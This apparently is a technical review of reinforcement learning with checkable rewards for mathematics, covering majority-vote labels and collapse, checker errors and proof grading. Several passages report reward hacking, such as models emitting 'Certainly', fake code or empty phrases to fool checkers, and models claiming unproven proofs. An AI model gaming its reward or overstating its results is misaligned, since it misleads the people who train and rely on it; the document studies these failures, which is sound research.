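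Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, it did nearly as well as when the researchers trained it on the real answers. Gupta and Joshi warn that this model's earlier training may have included problems from both tests, which makes its scores unreliable. But Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Both figures can be true because each problem has one majority answer, but each attempt gets its own reward. Suppose the correct answer is 50 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 7, 30, 45, 81, 96 and 50. The majority answer, 12, is wrong. The two attempts that gave 12 earn 1 and the correct attempt earns 0, so those three rewards are wrong. The other five attempts are wrong and earn 0, so five of the eight rewards are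 correct.

In general, if the label for a problem is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

$$1 - m - c$$

where m is the share of attempts that give the majority answer and c is the share that give the correct one. If the label is right, every reward is right. An overall figure of 92% therefore requires 0.37 + 0.63 × (1 − m − c) = 0.92, so m + c must average about 0.13 on the wrongly labelled problems. That is plausible, because the model's answers were widely scattered. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts on average.

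The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the model solved only about 13% of problems at first. A checker that rejected every attempt would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example with eight attempts, GRPO would give each of the two wrong answers an advantage of +1.73 and the correct one −0.58. Most of the rewards in that example are right, but the update still pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

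### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a better explanation in how training combines problems. The trainer adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems, 256 in their main experiment, and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction.

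For B changes of typical length L, the length of the total follows from

$$\text{total}^2 = B\,L^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\,\rho\big)$$

where ρ measures how closely the changes agree in direction, on average. With 256 changes of length 1, the total has a length of 16 if their directions are unrelated and 256 if they are identical. At ρ = 0.022, the value that Wilson and colleagues measured for true labels on problems with a correct majority, it is about 41. The errors from wrong majorities agreed no more than random rewards would. As the batch grows, they become small compared with what the model learns from the correct labels.

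In a separate test, the researchers reversed 20% of the true rewards. Choosing them at random left the expected direction of training unchanged. But when the researchers instead chose the rewards for the longest correct and shortest incorrect attempts, the cosine between the resulting direction and the right one fell to 0.29.

Even so, majority labels were less effective than real answers. After 20 steps with either kind of label, a single attempt was 24 to 26 percentage points more likely to be correct on MATH-500. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority labels, compared with 84.5% with real answers. Training with majority labels mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, while training with real answers also corrected many of those usual answers.

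### Collapse in longer training

In longer runs on larger sets of problems, accuracy eventually falls. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with majority labels on the roughly 17,000 problems of the DAPO dataset, it at first matched or even beat a model trained on the reference answers. Its measured reward then kept rising while its accuracy on three contest tests fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

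The formula 1 − m − c helps explain this fall. The rewards were mostly correct at first because wrong answers were scattered, but training the model to agree with itself removes the scatter. If every attempt at a problem gives the same wrong answer, m is 1 and every reward for that problem is wrong. A model that answered 0 to every question would earn the maximum reward.

He and colleagues also show how fast agreement can grow. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. If each round of training went all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

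$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 30% rises to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

The researchers varied the settings and also tried rewarding the model's confidence instead of agreement among its attempts, but nearly every version eventually got worse. Training collapsed sooner with more attempts per vote, within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

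Small sets of problems are an exception. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, but training on 512 or more did. Scores on other tests improved even when the model trained on 32 problems chosen because nearly all their majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes a few answers and otherwise changes little. These results fit poorly with Wilson and colleagues' expectation that errors accumulate when training repeatedly returns to the same problems. Their analysis did not go beyond 20 steps of training, which is too few to settle the matter.

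Some systems combine majority labels with a model that proposes problems. In one of them, R-Zero, the proposer is rewarded for problems on which the solver is about 50% confident, according to He and colleagues. Like close games in Go self-play, such problems are a good choice if the labels are reliable. They are risky with majority labels, because a close vote is the most likely to change when repeated. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies prompts whose label may change when the model answers again.

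### Adding a few outside checks

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but uses Lean to check the winning answer. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. The system then translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the solutions with that answer earn 1 and the others 0. Lean checks only one answer per problem, which reduces the computation needed.

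If the system finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. The system then favours the most common of the remaining answers. Suppose four attempts agree on an unproved answer, two give a second answer, and the last two each give a different one. After GRPO's scaling, the two attempts with the second answer have an advantage of about +1.46, the two attempts with unique answers about −1.37, and the four in the majority almost zero. Favouring the second answer is only a guess, but it avoids reinforcing the unproved majority answer.

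The researchers trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on nine tests, which also covered programming, following instructions and general knowledge.

| Model | Reference answers | Majority vote alone | Majority vote with Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.56 | 32.64 | 35.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.53 | 30.92 | 31.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.90 | 41.42 | 43.90 |

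With Lean, all three models did about as well as with reference answers, even though errors in translation made the check imperfect.

When the system rewarded the majority answer even without a proof, the smallest model's average fell to 28.26. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse. By their formula, however, this version should give exactly the same rewards as majority voting alone, which scored 32.64. The gap of more than four points probably comes from chance or a difference in the software, so small differences elsewhere in the results, including the 0.16 points between 35.40 and 35.56, may not mean much.

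Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review support the general finding. In one, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they picked them at random. In another, only 25% to 39% of the answers accepted by a checker that ran tools were correct. Using the checker only to give some votes more weight still improved on majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse.

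A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues had models judge their own Countdown solutions, which takes only simple arithmetic. The rewards became less accurate at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving. A model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while its base version succeeded with only one of them.

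### Training on games to improve mathematics

Some researchers have trained language models on games themselves to make the models better at reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, from a text-based collection called TextArena. Self-play on these games avoids the shortage of both problems and labels.

It is unclear what a model learns about mathematics by getting better at a game. A game contains no algebra, so any benefit has to come from general habits, such as working through cases or considering what could go wrong. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on small programs improved mathematics scores considerably, which makes such transfer more believable. But programs are closer to mathematics than most games are, and Toby Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning improves little beyond the tasks it trains on.

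If a model scored higher in mathematics after training on games, that alone would not show that winning had taught it the mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. A convincing study of games would therefore have to include several model families and a comparison with winners chosen at random. If random winners helped just as much, the improvement would not have come from winning.

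If all of a model's attempts at a problem share a mistake, a majority vote makes that mistake the label. Go's scoring rule avoids this because it doesn't depend on the players' judgment. KataGo and its copies all misjudged ring-shaped groups, but when an adversary captured one and won, the scoring rule still recorded a loss for KataGo. Python and Lean can provide an equally independent check on problems that a model sets itself, so the unlimited experience of self-play can carry over to mathematics wherever such a check is available.

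## What happens when the checker is wrong

A program that scores a finished Go game always identifies the right winner unless it has a bug. A mathematics checker can fail in more ways because it has to find an answer in a long text and compare it with a reference answer. It can reject a correct attempt (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

### Where the errors come from

The reference answer may be wrong or only one of several valid answers. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the dataset stores 23, the checker will reject 29. A better comparison program can't fix this, because 23 and 29 are different numbers.

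A checker can also make errors when it extracts the answer from the text. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested several versions of a math checker on 120 wrong answers. A version that took the first number in the text as the answer accepted 100 of them. A text can mention the right number early and still end with a wrong answer. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer reduced the false positives to 28, and matching numbers more strictly reduced them to 0.

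A checker can also make mistakes when it compares the model's answer with the reference answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is written as 1/3. Some comparisons depend on context that is hard to write into rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, and of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

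Developers can have a language model read the question, the reference answer and the new answer and decide whether the two answers agree. The model may correctly match "NaCl" with "sodium chloride", but it also makes mistakes. Even people do not always agree on these comparisons. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared answers to about 4,000 advanced science and mathematics questions, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

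### How often checkers err

Checkers that apply fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on mathematics problems and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct (precision). The share of correct answers they accepted (recall) was much lower. Gupta and Joshi put average recall on mathematics at 0.86 to 0.93, so these checkers reject 7 to 14 of every 100 correct answers. Recall fell to 0.78 on the hardest of Huang and colleagues' four datasets. It was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

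In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two large language models re-examine 226,000 answers that a widely used rule checker had rejected. Both models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in either the submitted answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

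That 38.5% is the share of rejected attempts that were correct, not the false-negative rate. Suppose a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 attempts, all of them correct, and rejects 400, of which 154 (38.5%) are also correct. Its false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts it rejected, which is 154 of 754, or about 20%.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without relying on anyone's judgment. A program rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects one has made an error. Xin tested four checker configurations, each only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

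| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic comparisons | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for mathematical notation | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% |

The last two are the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's errors, and such errors are much easier to fix than misread algebra. The cascade returned no verdict on the 12.7% of rewrites it couldn't read and accepted all the others. These percentages do not predict how often a checker will fail in training, since models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

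Xin also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it correctly rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. This error would never show up in training on AIME problems, because their answers are all below 1,000.

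Language models used as checkers accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. In tests by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Models trained specifically for checking do better. One reached 96.48% accuracy on chemistry questions in *VerifyBench*, but Li and colleagues found that these models still fail to recognize valid answers in unusual forms. General-purpose models recognized more of these answers but were less consistent.

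### How random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. Let r* be the true reward, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward that the checker gives. A wrong attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability a, and a correct one with probability 1 − b. If errors depend on nothing else, one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid r^*\,] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

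If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, an attempt's average reward is a plus the true reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a and leaves the differences in true reward multiplied by J. A finished Go game is scored without error, so a = b = 0 and J = 1.

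For the rule checker on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. For the model checker, it is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 25 are correct. The rule checker rewards about 22 of the correct attempts and none of the wrong ones. The model checker rewards about 21 correct attempts and 25 wrong ones, so more than half of its rewards go to wrong answers. Training on these rewards can still improve the model, because the checker rewards correct attempts more often (83.8% of the time) than wrong ones (33.6%).

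GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the checker's errors change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that a correct attempt's average advantage then exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ. In a large group with 25% correct attempts, this gap is 2.31 with a perfect checker, 2.15 with the rule checker and 1.01 with the model checker.

If J is 0, correct and wrong attempts are equally likely to earn a reward, so the rewards contain no information about correctness. This happens when a checker accepts attempts at random (a = b = 0.5) or accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0). Random rewards have still raised some models' test scores, but for other reasons. If J is negative (for example, −0.2 when a = b = 0.6), wrong attempts earn rewards more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse on average.

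Rad and colleagues also derive how fast a model improves. In the simplest version of their theory, p is the probability of a wrong attempt, η is the size of the training steps, and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

As long as J is positive, p keeps falling towards zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of training but not its final result. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. Their experiments on programming problems confirmed that accuracy starts to fall when J drops below zero.

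In practice, random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that training in Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3 ended with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the theory on grade-school word problems and found that a gap in accuracy remained even when much more computation went into sampling extra attempts per problem. The theory's prediction, however, concerns longer training. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also make the loss of accuracy permanent. Errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model.

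False negatives are especially harmful on hard problems. If only one of eight attempts is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the group gives GRPO no training signal. Early in a training run by Xu and colleagues, the rule checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, but the figure fell to 35% when language models rechecked the attempts. The rule checker had therefore rejected every correct attempt on 15% of the problems. False negatives also tend to affect several attempts at the same problem. If the checker can't parse the notation in a reference answer, it may reject every correct attempt, which makes b equal to 1 for that problem even if the average is low.

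### Errors that a model can exploit

The formula for J assumes that a wrong attempt's chance of a reward doesn't depend on its content. Real checkers are programs that usually give the same text the same verdict. An error is systematic if it depends on a property of the attempt, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to avoid systematic false negatives and to produce systematic false positives.

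Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared these kinds of error by training two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they knew every correct answer. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of these problems.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
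|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% | 82.2–85.3% | 80.0–89.7% |
| Rejects correct answers in one format | 85.1–85.2% | 84.6–93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random checker errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B clearly lost accuracy when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the models changed the format of their answers. In an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual.

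When the keyword was "Certainly", the model began its solutions with that word and then calculated properly. Once nearly every attempt earned a reward, the model had nothing left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by an invented result. Each reward for this habit made real calculation rarer.

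Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They take all attempts that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

S is the set of attempts that contain trigger t, and A* is the true advantage. A negative conditional advantage means that attempts with the trigger are worse than average. The researchers then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. If the phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, training tended to collapse. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative one tended to disappear before the model could exploit them. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first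 appeared in 12.8% of the initial attempts and the second in 5.9%. The model trained with the first phrase ended with 2% accuracy, and the model trained with the second reached 89%.

A checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training will go. In one test, a checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When it was changed to accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A likely reason is that errors on both sides leave the correct answer in the middle of the rewarded range, while errors on one side push the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

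The trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" earned a wrong answer a reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A correct answer always earned the reward, so solving the problem earned more reward on average. A run with a 32-billion-parameter model produced the same three patterns of delay, plateau and collapse. However, all the checker errors were artificial, and real checkers may have several kinds at once.

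### Exploits in real checkers

Models used as checkers have unintended weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a judge that tended to approve answers consisting only of a stock opening phrase. By the end, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were one such phrase with no solution after it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

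Better test results do not guarantee a safer checker. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognize correct answers that a rule checker had rejected. Its recall on such answers rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it as part of the reward for training another model. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by the much larger model GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The checker caused no collapse when used without the extra training, although that version also accepted many nonsense answers in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to find the original checker's flaws.

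A model checker that gives only a verdict leaves less to manipulate than one that writes out its reasoning first. Most of the model checkers Huang and colleagues tested do write out their reasoning, and a misleading answer can steer it. When they trained with a verdict-only checker, which was more reliable, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgment throughout.

A Go program searches as persistently as a reasoning model for anything that raises its reward. But AlphaGo Zero could not get credit for a position that only looked won, because the scoring rule counts the whole board.

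### When the reference answers are wrong

A wrong reference answer causes systematic errors. The checker rejects every correct attempt at that problem, so b is 1, and accepts the share m of wrong attempts that match the reference. J is therefore 1 − m − 1 = −m, which is never positive. A wrong reference does the most harm when it is the model's most common mistake on that problem, because m is then largest.

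*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved considerably even though it was trained with its own wrong answers as the references. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that 8 were correct. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 examine any that still looked wrong. Removing the problems whose references were correct cut the data by 16.4% and left 12,769 problems.

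A model trained on incorrect reference answers scored lower than one trained on correct references, by 9.0 percentage points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on the AMC, an easier contest. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. However, its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct references, because the model already tended to give the answers that were rewarded. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop.

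In a further test with random integers as the reference answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The formula for J predicts almost no change, since hardly any attempt would match a random number. GRPO may explain the difference, because it gives an attempt an advantage of +3.87 when it is the only one of 16 marked correct, and here nearly every attempt marked correct was a wrong guess that happened to match the random integer.

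### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's 2026 paper, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, seems to contradict Zhu and Kang's. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Plesner et al. found that random errors of up to 15% did little damage. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for training without errors.

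Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of error. If a checker reverses 40% of rewards at random, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the rewards still favor correct answers on average. When every reference answer is one of the model's own mistakes, J is negative. Rad and colleagues, whose theory supports the optimistic view, acknowledge that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

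The titles also exaggerate the difference between the measured losses. Reversing 40% of the rewards lowered the score on MATH-500 by about 4 points. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, making half of the references wrong lowered the score on the same test by a little over 3 points, and making 10% wrong lowered the average across their tests by 1.5 points. The models and methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but moderate amounts of either error seem to do moderate harm. The word "destructive" fits the runs in which every reference was wrong.

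The damage depends on more than the kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4 and in theory the model should only have learned more slowly. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing 15% of whole groups did. In a third study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, so a developer can't assume that one model will tolerate errors as well as another. That study trained without GRPO's clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

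### Remedies and what they cost

The most common remedy is to send rejected answers to a second checker. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this. It raised the average scores of two models by 2.6 and 2.8 points, with only 6% training overhead. However, much of the gain came from a new test the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was about 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. Huang and colleagues added an untrained second checker, which raised scores by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

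A second checker can also introduce false positives. Suppose it recovers 60% of the correct answers that the MATH-500 rule checker rejects. This reduces b by 0.6 × 0.104, or about 0.062. If the second checker accepts more than 6.2% of wrong answers, a rises by more than b falls, and J gets worse. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often their checker accepts wrong answers.

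Developers can also correct the training signal mathematically if they know the error rates. The simplest correction replaces the reward r with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With the model checker's rates, an accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.336)/0.502 ≈ 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.336/0.502 ≈ −0.67. A correct attempt therefore averages 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 ≈ 1, and a wrong one 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 ≈ 0, just as with a perfect checker. Individual rewards are still noisy, and dividing by J, here 0.502, amplifies the noise more when J is small. GRPO's scaling would also cancel the correction, so the trainer has to apply the correction after scaling.

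Cai and colleagues also devised a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. With real checkers, their corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates the error rates before correcting the signal, and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. Neither method has been shown to work against exploitable false positives. Zhu and Kang found that Cai and colleagues' correction failed against wrong references, even with the true error rates. An average error rate doesn't identify which problems have wrong references.

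The effective remedy for wrong references is to correct them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions by hand, each with a stored query as its reference, and found errors in 372. They corrected these and had a second person verify every correction. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original. Correction takes skilled work, but 600 examples were enough to produce this gain.

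Exploitable errors are harder to remove. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers retrained judges to reject the empty phrases that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives and cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. But a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

If a much more reliable checker exists but is impractical to use all the time, using it occasionally can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker for one step in ten, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct calculations.

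## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A checker that reads every answer correctly and uses only correct reference answers can still reward bad mathematics, because a faulty argument can lead to a correct answer.

A reward based only on the final answer can give full credit to faulty reasoning. Suppose a model must find how many regions a disc is divided into when five points on its edge are joined in pairs by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside the disc. With one, two, three and four points, the counts are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A model that assumes the doubling continues will answer 16, which is correct, but the same rule gives 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31. Another model may reason that the disc starts as one region and gains one for each of the 10 lines and one for each of the 5 crossings, which also gives 16. Both attempts earn a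 reward of 1.

An answer check penalizes the doubling argument on problems with six or more points. But GRPO compares a model's attempts with one another, so if pattern-spotting succeeds 60% of the time and careful derivation 30%, training makes pattern-spotting more common.

### How often a guess is right

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. For a yes-or-no question the chance is 1 in 2. Suppose a model properly solves a share s of its problems and guesses on the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly. The share of its correct answers that are guesses is

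$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

If the model properly solves 10% of the problems, the format of the answer makes an enormous difference:

| Type of guess | Chance of being right | Correct answers overall | Share of these that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Guess among 20 plausible answers | 5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 55% | 82% |

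The middle row is often the realistic one, because a model can rule out most answers by their size or by trying small cases. Yes-or-no questions also get past the usual filter for uninformative groups, which removes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Eight blind guesses at such a question include both right and wrong answers 99.2% of the time, so GRPO nearly always reinforces the correct guesses, even though none involved reasoning.

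Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model has to find a general rule that explains how a set of examples is labelled, but the checker tests only whether the model's answer produces the right labels. Models trained with checkable rewards learned to list the label of each example instead of finding a rule, and one of them did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A program can easily recognize such a list, but finding an invalid step in a mathematical solution usually takes an expert, so studies that count only soundly reasoned answers require much more work.

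### Theorems have no answer to match

Some problems have no final answer for a checker to compare. In the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), k and d are positive integers, and the task is to prove that, for every large enough odd number n, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The conclusion is already in the question, so a valid proof and an invalid one can end with the same sentence.

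Problem 5 asks for an answer as well as a proof. For which positive integers k is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

a whole number for every positive integer n? With n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. This line of arithmetic rules out every odd k and suggests the correct answer, "all even k". Most of the work is in proving that every even k succeeds for every n, and a checker that reads only the final answer would award full marks without it.

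In Go, too, a player can make a bad move and still win. But a strong opponent will usually exploit the mistake, so over many games the move lowers the player's win rate. A written solution has no opponent, so if the reward depends only on the final answer, a false step that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't lower the model's reward, however often the model repeats it.

An invalid step in a proof is a mistake even if the theorem is true, whereas a Go move is a mistake only if it could cost the player the game against perfect play. A player can still make such mistakes and win, because the opponent may not be able to exploit them. KataGo trained against copies of itself, for example, and they never exposed its trouble with ring-shaped groups.

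### What happened when experts read the proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release. They eventually tested eleven models, and each model attempted each problem four times. Two experts graded every solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions was perfect. On contests that require only a number, the leading models of the time did about as well as top human competitors.

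USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the missing proofs explain only part of this difference. Problem 5 is better evidence, because its answer is easy to guess, yet no model averaged more than 0.3 points on it. Alibaba's QwQ model worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a boxed answer, which seems plausible, though one unusual solution can't establish it.

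Flawed logic was the most common kind of error. Models also called essential steps "trivial", or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern would continue, like the model that answers 32 for six points on a circle. The graders were most worried that the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. A model reported that it had no rigorous solution in only two attempts, both by o3 on Problem 2.

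Six problems are too few to rank the four leading models. The graders also knew more than they should have about the five models the team added after the first round. Neither weakness changes the conclusion that models scoring below 5% did poorly.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave 7 points for a complete proof and 0 if any essential step was missing. A frontier model that had not written the proof audited each solution, and three former olympiad medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 of 42 in its developer's software and 32.0 in AutoFyn, a system for running models on long tasks. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

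Bluffing has also become much rarer in the best models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. One such claim is that there is a finite group of odd order in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. No such group exists, so any claimed proof must be wrong, and the judge doesn't need to find the faulty step. GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof on the problems from August 2026, and it labelled every incorrect answer on a companion test as a guess. The refuted-claim problems measure honesty more than skill, since a model could do perfectly on them by never saying it has a proof.

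Models from earlier in 2026 still showed a large gap between their scores on answers and on proofs at research level. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests proofs in theoretical computer science and lists the same models' scores on answer-only tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, final answers | 100% | 100% |
| Questions from research papers (June 2026), final answers | 83.6% | 70.0% |
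| *TCSAlgBench*, problems proved within five runs | 18.1% | 4.5% |

The second row is a fairer comparison than the first because its questions also come from research. But the two tests use different problems and count success differently, so the table can't show how much of the drop is due to having to write a proof.

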